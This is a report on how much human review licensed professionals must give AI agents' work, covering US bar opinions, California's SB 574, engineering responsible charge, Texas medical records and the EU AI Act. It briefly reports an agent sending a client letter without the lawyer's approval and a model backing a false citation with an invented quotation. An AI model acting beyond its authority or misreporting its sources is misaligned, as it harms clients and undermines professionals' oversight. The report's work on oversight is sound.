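# Human Review of AI Agents' Work When a Named Professional Answers for It

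## What does it mean for a professional to answer for an AI agent's work?

In the licensed professions, a named person answers for work that someone or something else may have done. A solicitor who puts a claim before a court answers for its contents, even when a trainee drafted it. An audit partner answers for the opinion issued in their name, and a physician answers for their prescriptions. AI agents now draft court papers, test audit evidence and propose prescription renewals, in volumes no trainee could match. Human review is a person's check of that work. All three professions have yet to settle how much the person has to check, when, and how closely, and the answers depend on a few terms that people tend to use loosely.

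### What an agent is

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the Singapore regulator IMDA acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA does find that most agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, stresses independence. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) defines an agentic system as one that can pursue a goal across several steps without step-by-step human instruction. This report combines the two in a working definition of an agent as an AI system that carries out a task of several steps, often using tools, without instructions for each step.

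An AI agent is built around a language model, which receives a goal in ordinary language and produces a plan. The model then calls a tool, such as a web search, a database query, a calculator or a connection to an email account, and uses the result to choose the next step. It repeats this cycle until the task is complete. Engineers call the code that connects the model to its tools "scaffolding". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the past year's increasingly powerful agents to advances in combining models with tools.

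Garfield.Law is a working example, or close to one. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised it as the first firm in England and Wales to offer regulated legal services purely through AI. The Law Society of Ireland reported the news as *AI law firm sends £2 debt-chaser letters*. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes the process. The client uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is out of time, looks at the public company register for signs that the debtor is solvent, and drafts either a polite reminder or a letter before action (the formal warning that precedes a claim). If the debtor replies, the system reviews the reply, asks the client for missing facts and drafts a response. It can then issue the claim, apply for judgment in default and prepare the papers for trial. The SRA says Garfield is not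 autonomous because the client approves each step. Garfield is relevant here because it carries out a chain of steps that can end in a document before a court, even if a strict definition of an agent might exclude it.

That chain separates an agent's work from a chatbot's answer. With a chatbot, a person asks, reads the answer and decides what to do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their outputs, while agents can cause it directly. If a chatbot gets a debtor's address wrong, the error appears on a screen where a person can still catch it, but an agent with access to the outgoing mail may already have sent the letter.

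The chain also hides mistakes. Suppose an agent misreads the date on an invoice. It then uses the wrong date to check whether the claim is out of time, calculate interest and draft the claim. The results are consistent with each other, so a solicitor who reads only the draft sees nothing wrong. The FRC calls the growth of small errors as later components process them "amplification risk". It also sorts the failures of language models into five kinds: fabricated information, omissions, distortions of meaning, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. Omissions are probably the hardest for a reviewer to catch, because if the agent leaves out a part-payment, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing.

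### Doing, checking, answering and paying

When people call a solicitor "responsible" for an agent's draft, they may mean that the solicitor did the work, checked it, must account for it, or must pay if it causes a loss. When an agent writes the draft, one of these can be true without the others, and much confusion about human review comes from treating one as proof of another.

The work itself is the easiest part to hand over to an agent, but agents can also do some of the checking. The FRC describes systems in which one language model critiques another's output, or a simple rules-based component confirms that a document has the required fields and that its figures agree. These checks can catch a lot, but somebody still has to decide whether they were good enough for the particular document and client. The FRC believes that the limits of language models always leave some risk of a deficient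 output.

Being accountable means having to explain the work to a client, a court or a regulator, and bearing the professional consequences if the explanation fails. The accountable professional is the named, usually licensed, person in that position. Sign-off is the act by which they adopt an output as their own. In Garfield's case, the SRA made clear that named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. Accounting firms had reached a similar position by 2024. In NYSSCPA's *Firms Report on Who Their 'Humans in the Loop' Are*, an executive at the accounting firm RSM said that each AI output there has a specific professional who takes responsibility for it. An agent cannot be the accountable professional because it holds no licence that a regulator could suspend, and no disciplinary tribunal can call it to a hearing.

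Legal liability, the duty to compensate someone for a loss, can fall on yet another party. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms, which is an expert reading of existing law, not new law. As Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable, and nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee. An employer can, however, be liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully, and the developer of a narrowly targeted application may be liable too. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists failure to supervise or verify outputs among the possible grounds of negligence, along with failure to adopt AI tools that have become standard practice, so avoiding agents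 may not protect a professional from liability.

If an employed solicitor signs a claim for the wrong sum and the client loses money, the firm may have to pay compensation, while the solicitor has to explain the error to the regulator. If the court spots the mistake first, there may be no loss to compensate, but the solicitor still has to explain it. A solicitor who signs without reading is fully accountable for the document, even though nobody checked it. A signature therefore shows who answers for a document, but it is weak evidence that anyone reviewed it. Professions have different rules about how much review they require.

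### What "human in the loop" covers

A person involved in an AI system's work is usually called a "human in the loop". The FRC applies the term to anyone who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it is running. This covers both a solicitor who checks every line against the client's invoices and one who clicks "approve" repeatedly with little scrutiny.

The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* illustrates the complaint with an imagined system for student enquiries. The system sorts each message, ranks its urgency and drafts a reply, and a member of staff then sees a summary with three options: approve, edit or refer. The summary may omit the fact that mattered, and with dozens of cases waiting, approval is the fastest way through them, yet the workflow diagram still shows a human decision. Kent's proposed test is whether the person can recognise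 an error and has a clear way to correct it, which is a sensible minimum. A reviewer who cannot see the source documents fails it, however diligent they are, as does one who has no power to stop the reply.

Timing matters as much as access, and human review comes in at least three forms:

- **Approval before release.** The agent stops at a checkpoint, a defined point at which a person reviews or approves before the work continues or goes out. This can prevent harm altogether. It also delays every item that has to wait for it, including the great majority that were fine.
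- **Monitoring during the work.** A person follows the agent as it runs and can pause or stop it. Monitoring can catch a bad turn early, but only while somebody is paying attention.
- **Retrospective review.** A person checks outputs after their release. It cannot save the first recipient of a bad letter. It can lead to a correction, and it can stop the agent from making the same mistake all month.

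IMDA uses a similar scale of human involvement. At one end, a person approves every action. Further along, the agent needs approval only at significant steps, such as a payment, and then only at critical ones. At the far end it needs none, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. A firm can use several settings at once, for example by requiring approval for court claims and auditing polite reminders later.

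How people use these options is less well documented than what frameworks recommend. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used coding agents at work. The developers set limits on the agent beforehand, planned tasks with it, and checked its output when it had finished. They rarely watched it live. The checking they discussed most was what the researchers call "post hoc review". This happens after the agent has finished but often before the code goes into use, so much of it counts as approval before release in this report's terms. Practice varied a lot with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

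The sample was small and narrow, since 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. The findings may also overstate how easily other professionals can check an agent's work. A developer can run the code and see whether it breaks, but a solicitor can check a claim form only by going back to the invoice, the contract and the client.

### The time that review puts back

Automation saves time by removing human steps from a process, and each review adds one back. The time, money and delay that review adds are usually called friction. Agents make the problem worse because they speed up drafting far more than checking. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that in scientific research an AI system may produce an analysis within moments, but establishing that it is reliable can still mean reading the original sources or reproducing the result. That work takes just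 as long when the analysis turns out to be sound. Similarly, the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found code they had not written slower to understand than their own.

Somebody has to pay for the hours spent checking, which are easy to leave out of the accounts. *Verified, not generated* (2026), which concerns AI-written study materials at a university, argues for checking by a named tutor and for counting that time in workloads, because otherwise the apparent efficiency becomes unpaid work for junior teachers. For software, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a ratio called the "Verification Tax", which is the cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. A low ratio is not necessarily good, because reviewers may be approving code without properly checking it.

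*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured that danger in an experiment. Some reviewers were falsely told that a drafter made errors 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of their 40 reviews, while reviewers told the true rate looked something up every time. The misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but it let a wrong figure through to the client in 22.5% of briefings. The experiment counted each such error as 600 minutes of later trouble, an average of 135 minutes per draft. The 600 is an assumption, and the reviewers appear to have been language models working from a prompt, so the exact balance between time saved and time lost can't be assumed to hold in a law office. All 16 errors that got through across the whole experiment came from reviews that never looked at a line that would have exposed them.

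IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. According to the University of Kent account, reviewing everything can also be counterproductive, because hundreds of low-risk approvals make reviewers less likely to read carefully while everyone assumes the risk is under control.

### A running example

An invented case makes the trade-off easier to follow. All its figures are made up, and they come from no real firm.

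An agent drafts 1,000 debt-claim documents a month for one solicitor, who signs them. Three per cent of the documents contain a material error, meaning one that affects the outcome, such as a wrong sum, a wrong defendant or a claim brought too late. Reviewing a document takes the solicitor 15 minutes and costs £25. The solicitor catches 60% of the errors. Each uncaught error costs £2,000 on average.

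Four quantities describe what is going on:

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *p* | Share of the agent's outputs with a material error before review | 3%, or 30 documents a month |
| Detection rate, *d* | Share of the erroneous outputs that the reviewer catches | 60%, or 18 of the 30 |
| False correction rate, *f* | Share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong | Zero, for now |
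| Residual error | Share of released outputs that still contain a material error after review | 1.2%, or 12 documents, under full review |

Reviewers sometimes change a figure that was right. If the solicitor had a false correction rate of 1% on the 970 correct documents, that would add about ten new errors to the twelve the solicitor missed, nearly doubling the residual error.

Reading everything would take 250 hours and cost £25,000 a month. A 40-hour week gives about 173 hours a month, so one person could not do it, even with no client meetings or holidays. Whether the reading is worth the cost depends on the errors it prevents. In the real market, Garfield charges £7.50 for a letter before action, according to Legal Futures, which is less than a third of what one review costs in the example. Its founder said at the launch that he was watching all the documents the system generated and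 planned to move to risk-based sampling once he was confident in them.

He would need a basis for his confidence. The example provides one by stating *p* and *d*, but a real solicitor knows neither and sees only 18 corrected documents at the end of the month. A reviewer who detects 60% of errors would find 18 if the agent made 30, but so would a perfect reviewer if it made 18, or a reviewer who detects 30% if it made 60.

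## What do professional rules require a person to check?

Professional rules rarely set an acceptable error rate or a minimum detection rate. They require competence, supervision and judgment, and the solicitor with 1,000 claims a month has to decide how many hours of reading that means. Lawyers in the United States have some of the most detailed guidance on applying these requirements to AI, and much of the debate about how much checking is enough has taken place there. Engineers and physicians have less written guidance on AI, but some of their rules require more.

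### How much the ABA lets a lawyer skip

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct, which US states adapt for their own lawyers, and publishes opinions on how to interpret them. The opinions are advisory, but state bars, the professional bodies for lawyers in each state, often follow them. The ABA issued its first opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. According to LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI, ABA Says Lawyers Must Have* (2024), the ABA warned lawyers never to rely on or submit AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task.

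The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer need not read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts, comparing them with the summaries and finding the summaries accurate. The ABA also accepts that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's past experience with it gives reasonable grounds to trust it.

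The contract example permits lawyers to sample but gives few instructions for doing it. The ABA doesn't say how large the smaller set should be. A random sample of 20 documents from the invented debt-claim agent, which has a 3% error rate, would contain no errors about 54% of the time, so finding none in a sample that size is weak evidence of accuracy. The ABA also doesn't say when to repeat the test, although a vendor may replace the underlying model a month later. The example also involves a single repeated task, whereas an agent that chooses its own steps may do something on the next case that it never did during the test.

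The allowance for legal tools is harder to defend, because researchers have measured how often such tools go wrong. Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of the questions were deliberately based on false premises, and the products date from 2024, so the rates are not a reliable estimate for current tools. The objection doesn't depend on the exact rates, because a lawyer's experience of a tool includes only the errors the lawyer noticed. Someone who checks less as trust grows will notice fewer errors, and may take that as a reason to check even less.

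The ABA is stricter about court papers. Before submitting AI output to a court, a lawyer must review it, including the analysis and citations, and correct any errors of law or fact. The solicitor in the debt-claim example could perhaps use the contract example to justify checking only a sample of the reminder letters, but not of the claims themselves.

### California, Oregon and Alabama on agents

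Opinion 512 dealt with generative AI in general, but in 2026 several state bars addressed agents specifically. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a 2023 version after the California Supreme Court asked for advice on agents. The new version tells lawyers not to let an agent make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review". Lawyers remain responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice and filings.

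The guidance requires a lawyer to review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and an agent may not file papers or communicate with the court by itself. An agent also may not automatically send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. These rules would cover many debt-collection letters as well as claims.

California also requires lawyers to have stronger controls the more an agent can do without a person. Lawyers must reassess a system periodically, because updates change it, and whenever they use it for a new kind of legal task. This fills one of the gaps in the ABA's contract example. Some of the controls could be automated, like the cross-checking between models that the FRC describes, but the lawyer's approval of court papers could not.

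If the debt-claim firm were in California, its lawyer would have to review all 1,000 claims, more than one person can read in a month at 15 minutes each. The firm could hire a second lawyer, take on fewer claims, or cut each review to ten minutes. The guidance requires a lawyer to review every court document but leaves the depth of review to the lawyer, and it doesn't specify whether ten minutes would still be meaningful. A busy firm is therefore most likely to save time by reviewing each document less thoroughly. Garfield's founder, who planned to move to sampling, could not do so for court claims under this guidance.

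The guidance lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge for the time they spend reviewing and editing AI output, so clients will pay some of the cost of review. Firms that charge a fixed fee have to cover that cost themselves.

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), also known as Formal Opinion 2026-208, covers a narrower subject, systems that talk to potential clients on a law firm's website. In its main example, a lawyer gives an agent the goal of engaging a new client. The agent creates further agents to collect the person's details, draft an engagement letter and update the firm's records, and one of them sends the letter without consulting the lawyer. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes, so the lawyer may now owe duties to a stranger even though no agent stated anything false.

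The Oregon State Bar treats a chatbot's communications differently from actions that an agent takes on its own. It says lawyers should review all of a chatbot's communications afterward so that they can promptly correct misstatements. The bar also considers it prudent for the system to notify a responsible lawyer automatically whenever an exchange might have created a client relationship, and it allows trained staff to check those exchanges. For actions that an agent takes on its own, such as sending an email, the bar considers it prudent to require a lawyer's approval. This advice is weaker than a requirement, but a lawyer who ignored it and accidentally acquired a client would have to explain that decision.

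Oregon and California both expect supervision but differ on whom or what the lawyer supervises. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) points out that Oregon applies its rule on nonlawyer assistance to the company providing the service and doesn't treat the agent itself as an assistant. Supervising a vendor mostly means checking its security, contract and track record. Under California's guidance, competence requires a lawyer to supervise the "technological agents" themselves, which is closer to reading a trainee's work. Checking the vendor isn't enough, because a lawyer could choose an excellent vendor and still send out a bad letter.

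The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (Formal Opinion 2026-01, 2026) covers both generative and agentic AI. The bar holds that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers are fully responsible for their work whether or not they used it. The obligations are the same for a sole practitioner and a large firm, though the bar accepts that their resources differ. The bar also expects lawyers to do some checking before the agent produces anything. The National Law Review reads the opinion to mean that a lawyer who fails to assess an AI vendor and its product could breach the duty of competence.

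The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include separate guidelines for verification and for "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". Cruz (2026), in *Florida Bar Considering New Agentic AI Guidelines*, reported in December that the Florida Bar's governors had also proposed guidelines.

### The dispute over "every AI output"

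California's guidance explains existing duties, but the State Bar also proposed adding AI provisions to its Rules of Professional Conduct, which caused a much sharper argument. Its ethics committee, COPRAC, approved a first draft on 13 March 2026. The title of LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) became the common description of the proposal, and the California Courts Newsroom (2026) used the same headline.

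The contested words were in a new comment, or explanatory note, to Rule 1.1 on competence. Under the draft, a lawyer would have to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" that the technology generated and the lawyer used in representing a client (quoted in Dent, 2026, *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*).

Dent notes that the proposed amendments changed only the comments, not the rules themselves. California treats comments as guidance on how to read a rule, so Esquire Solutions' *California Ethics Panel Turns Up the Heat on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) slightly overstates the amendments' force when it describes them as carrying disciplinary authority, unlike the advisory opinions of other states. Still, a lawyer accused of incompetence could expect the State Bar to cite the comment.

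Stephens (2026) argues against the draft in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*. He imagines a lawyer who tells an agent to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research counterarguments and write a response. The agent plans the work, searches, corrects itself and drafts, making many small decisions that the lawyer never sees. If "any output" means only the finished response, the lawyer may miss an error in an earlier step. If it covers every step, the lawyer has to retrace them all, which Stephens equates with doing the work by hand. He also asks when verification should happen and who counts as the supervising lawyer while an agent runs overnight.

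Stephens works for Steno, a company that sells technology and services to lawyers, so he has an interest in light rules. He also reads the draft inconsistently, accepting that "output" most naturally means the final product but then arguing that the comment points towards auditing every step. The draft covered only output that a lawyer used for a client, and an agent's discarded search results don't easily fit that description. He is more convincing when he argues that a polished final document can hide a mistake made ten steps earlier, as it would with the misread invoice date.

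COPRAC had replaced the wording three weeks before Stephens's column appeared. According to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 12 June version would have lawyers exercise professional judgment regarding "all aspects" of their use of technology, including inputs and outputs. The comment now used "verify" only for legal authorities that a lawyer cites to clients or other parties, and a separate comment to Rule 3.3 covered citations to courts. The new draft was less demanding in one way, since a lawyer can exercise judgment about an output without checking every line, but broader in another, because "all aspects" covers much more than output.

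In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, Morris (2026), a partner at a law firm, welcomed the revision but thought "all aspects" was still ambiguous. Taken literally, the phrase could oblige a lawyer to reconstruct hidden computations that no lawyer can meaningfully inspect, but a duty to review only the end product could be too weak for a high-risk agent. Morris proposed limiting the duty to "material" aspects, including any recommendations, decisions and actions that affect the client's case.

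Under his version the amount of review would depend on:

- how much the task matters
- how much autonomy and access the system has
- whether the lawyer can trace and trust its sources
- whether anyone outside the firm will receive the result or act on it
- what would probably happen if it were wrong.

Help with formatting would need little review, for example, and an agent that writes to the other side would need a lot. The weakness is that each lawyer decides what is material, and a disciplinary panel may disagree after something goes wrong. Unlike a strict rule, this approach also relies on lawyers' impressions, and they may rate a tool as low-risk because it is familiar, which is also the problem with the ABA's allowance.

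Much of this dispute conflates two kinds of checking that take very different amounts of time. A lawyer can retrace the agent's steps or compare its output with the evidence. Comparing the claim with the invoice would catch the misread date, and is far quicker than redoing the work. But this check comes too late if the agent has already sent the letter. It can also miss the part-payment if the agent chose which documents the lawyer would see, because a record of the payment may not be among them. A duty to inspect every step therefore seems excessive, but it also seems overconfident to assume that a careful check of the final document will always be enough.

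### What California enacted

The second comment period closed on 6 August 2026, and the amendments still appear to be pending. In November, WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) cited the Practical Guidance as the State Bar's position on reviewing AI output and did not mention an amended rule.

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 574, which governs lawyers' use of generative AI, on 30 September. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026). Benesch's *California’s New AI Law* (2026) links it to a series of court filings with invented citations and quotations.

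The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), requires two kinds of verification. Lawyers who use generative AI must take "reasonable steps" to verify that its outputs are accurate and to correct errors in any material they use. The duty for citations is much stricter. A lawyer responsible for submitting a paper filed in a California court must have "personally verified" every citation in it, whether the citation came from an AI system, a colleague or an old brief.

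Even that phrase leaves some room for argument. According to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), an earlier draft of the bill said "personally read and verified", and legislators later removed "read and". Under Mondaq's analysis, a lawyer may still delegate research but can't rely solely on someone else's check. The analysis also suggests that reasonable verification may involve confirming that the authority exists, is still good law and supports the point. Confirming that it supports the point seems to require reading at least part of the case.

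The law also forbids lawyers to "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI, but doesn't define "delegate" or "the practice of law". In Mondaq's view, this doesn't rule out firms built around automated workflows, but lawyers at such firms will need to make real decisions at substantive points, since nominal supervision may not be enough.

The strict duty to check citations does not cover the material errors in the debt-claim example. A simple claim for an unpaid invoice may cite no cases at all, and errors such as a wrong sum or a late claim all fall under "reasonable steps". Under California's existing rule on signing court papers, a signature similarly certifies that the factual claims have evidentiary support, or are likely to have it, after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators applied the absolute duty to citations because errors there had embarrassed lawyers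 most publicly. It is also one of the easier duties to carry out, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case exists.

### Responsible charge in engineering

The legal texts mostly concern what a lawyer does with an agent's work before it goes out. US engineering rules also cover the engineer's involvement during the work. A licensed engineer who seals a design must have been in "responsible charge" of it. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which state licensing boards use as a template, defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work.

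Under the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) position statement on responsible charge, an engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, and must make the engineering decisions personally or direct the people who make them. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them, with no involvement in the design, does not meet this requirement. The rule predates AI agents and is an awkward fit for them, because an engineer who checked every dimension of an agent's finished design and caught every error could still have no right to seal it.

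In Case 24-02, the NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes advisory opinions on professional conduct, considered an engineer who used AI to write a report on a contaminant and to draft plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer reviewed the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory look. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required. The board did not consider using AI drafting tools unethical in itself, but it found that the engineer had misused the tool and failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. It also objected to the engineer putting the client's confidential information into a public AI system without permission.

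The case offers limited guidance on agents because the engineer had barely reviewed the plans, which gave the board an easy failure to point to. A harder case would be an engineer who sets the loads, materials and safety margins, leaves an agent to work overnight, and examines the result carefully in the morning. Setting the criteria is a form of direction, but the agent may have made dozens of design choices before the engineer's review. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues planned tasks with their agents before letting them start, so they came closer to responsible charge than a lawyer who first sees a finished draft. State boards enforce their own versions of the rule, so what satisfies it may differ by state.

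### Medical records in Texas

Texas has one of the plainest rules on physicians' review of AI output. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, a health care practitioner may use AI to help with diagnosis, including recommendations on treatment based on the patient's record. The practitioner must review all records created with AI, in a way consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and must tell patients about the use of AI.

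"All" leaves no obvious room for sampling, but the statute doesn't specify what a physician must compare the record with. If an AI system leaves a symptom out of its note of a consultation, a physician who reads only the note may find nothing wrong. The physician was in the room and may remember the symptom, an advantage the solicitor with a stack of invoices doesn't have. The physician loses that advantage when an agent works from the file alone, as with the prescription renewals that Utah is trying out under a special arrangement.

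### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the AI system as well as the people who use it. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

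The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The people who carry it out must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

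None of this requires people to check every output, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows some exemptions for law enforcement and border control. In other cases, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but staff with every power on the list could still approve everything. Article 26 helps a little by requiring the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

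A law firm's drafting agent would probably fall outside these duties. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not AI that helps a private lawyer draft a claim.

The high-risk duties have not started. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), published by The National Law Review, gives both new dates.

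### The rules compared

In the table, "none specified" means that the text requires no particular record of the review. Keeping one is still wise, because the professional may later have to show that the review took place.

| Rule | Who is accountable | What a person must check | Is sampling allowed? | Record required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 (advisory) | The lawyer | As much as the tool and task call for, and everything that goes to a court | Yes for work such as contract summaries, after a successful test; no for court papers | None specified |
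| State Bar of California guidance (advisory) | The lawyer | All outputs, decisions, advice and filings | No express allowance; a lawyer must approve every court document | None specified |
| California SB 574 (from 1 January 2027) | The lawyer; the firm usually shares responsibility for citation breaches | Outputs, by reasonable steps; every citation in a court filing, personally | No for citations; unclear for other output | Disclosure of AI use to the court |
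| Oregon State Bar opinion (advisory) | The lawyer | All chatbot communications; approval of autonomous actions is "prudent" | No express allowance | None specified |
| Responsible charge (US engineering) | The engineer who seals the design | The design decisions as the work proceeds, and the finished documents | No; later review cannot replace direction of the work | Signature and seal |
| Texas SB 1188 | The health care practitioner | All records created with AI | No | The medical record, and disclosure to the patient |
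| EU AI Act, Article 14 and related duties (from December 2027) | The provider for the design; the deployer for assigning overseers | The system's operation; two people confirm each remote biometric match, with some exemptions | Yes in principle, apart from biometric matches | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |

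## How is a verification standard written?

The rules in the table above use words such as "review" and "reasonable steps", so a firm still has to decide what its reviewers will do. If it asks two reviewers to check the same debt claim, one might compare the sum with the invoice while the other reads for spelling and tone, and both could truthfully report that they checked it. A verification standard should prevent this by stating in writing what a reviewer must check, against what evidence, and what counts as a failure. Two competent people who apply it to the same document should reach the same result.

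Reviewers probably agree more often when a standard asks narrow questions. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) asked three legal analysts whether individual citations supported the statements citing them. All three agreed on nine of ten citations from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs. The sample was tiny and included no vaguer question for comparison, but three lawyers would probably agree less often on whether a whole brief was "accurate".

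### Turning "check the output" into a test

The first job is to list the ways the output can fail. The five faults of language models in the FRC's guidance are a good start, but a reviewer needs them in terms of the document at hand. For the invented debt-claim firm, the list might look like this:

| Failure | Example in a debt claim | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A delivery date that appears in no document | The delivery note |
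| Real source that does not support the claim | Interest claimed under clause 9, which deals with delivery | The clause itself |
| Omission | A missing part-payment | The client's bank records and full correspondence |
| Outdated rule | Last year's court fee | The court's fee list on the day of filing |
| Wrong scope | A claim on an invoice the client had written off | The client's written instructions |
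| Poor judgement | A claim against a debtor who cannot pay | No single document; the solicitor decides |

Without the last column, a reviewer could check the draft only against itself and would miss a misread invoice date. The entry for omissions requires bank records because the agent may have chosen which documents went into the file.

The firm then has to grade the failures. The FRC leaves auditors to judge how many deficiencies they can tolerate and how significant each one is, so it offers no scale to copy. Three grades are probably enough here:

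- A fatal error fails the whole document. Suing the wrong defendant is one. A misread invoice date is another, even if the claim turns out to be in time, because the mistake will have spread. The reviewer sends the document back instead of patching it.
- A correctable error affects the outcome, but the reviewer can fix it on the spot. Last year's court fee is an example. The reviewer then rechecks any total that included it.
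- A minor error, such as a misspelt street name that would not delay the post, does not count against the document.

Fatal and correctable errors are both material, so both belong in the error rate *p*. The firm might also fail any document with three or more correctable errors, because an agent that made three has probably made more. The number three is arbitrary, but reviewers can apply it more consistently than a standard like "too many".

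Each test also needs careful wording. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes how language models misapplied written criteria by accepting partial evidence for a whole requirement or by adding requirements that nobody had written. People can make both mistakes. If the test is "The sum matches the invoice," one reviewer might accept a match before tax, and another might demand a signed statement of account. A better test is "The principal equals the invoice total, including tax, minus every payment in the bank records. Nothing more is needed to pass."

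Finally, the standard has to specify who may decide. The FRC expects reviewers to be competent to spot the deficiencies in question, which sometimes takes a specialist. A paralegal can compare a sum with an invoice, but only the solicitor should be able to decide whether a debtor is worth suing or to waive a failure. If the standard doesn't name that person, the decision will fall to whoever is available at the deadline.

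### A court brief, citation by citation

Citations suit this treatment well, because the evidence is usually a published decision that anyone with the right subscription can open. A standard for a US brief could ask four things about each one:

| Question | Evidence | Fatal | Correctable | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | The decision itself, with matching name, court, year and reference | Not found after a full search, or the reference belongs to another case | A typing slip in the reference | An assistant may pass it; a lawyer decides on a failure |
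| Does it support the claim? | The cited page and enough around it to see whose view it is | The case does not support the statement | Right case, wrong page | A lawyer |
| Is it still good law? | A citator search on the day of filing, and any negative decisions it finds | A later court overruled it on the point cited | A missing note that a court limited it | A lawyer |
| Is the quotation exact? | The text of the decision, compared word for word | The words appear nowhere in it | A copying slip | An assistant or software |

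In California, the last column will have to change in January 2027, when SB 574 starts requiring the responsible lawyer to personally verify every citation.

In an example from Verma, a passage about securities law cites a 1993 appeals court decision, *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, for the idea that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page number from 364, which was correct, to 371. The case exists, so the citation passes the first question, but it fails the second because page 371 is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City and doesn't contain the quoted words. A reviewer who searched the rest of the decision would find the right page and mark the error as correctable. The reviewer would need a separate search to check whether the case is still good law. When Verma gave the altered citation to OpenAI's GPT-5, the model accepted it and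 supported its answer with a quotation that does not appear on the page.

Checking whether a cited case exists is usually the easy part, but database results can mislead. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned lawyers who had cited invented cases, and attached one of them to his decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts how Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, then carried the fake case's full text with working links before removing it within days. The opposite problem is more common, because free databases lack many genuine cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) used 132 genuine citations that returned nothing from the free database CourtListener. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. The standard should therefore name the databases to search and treat "not found" in a free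 one as a reason to look further.

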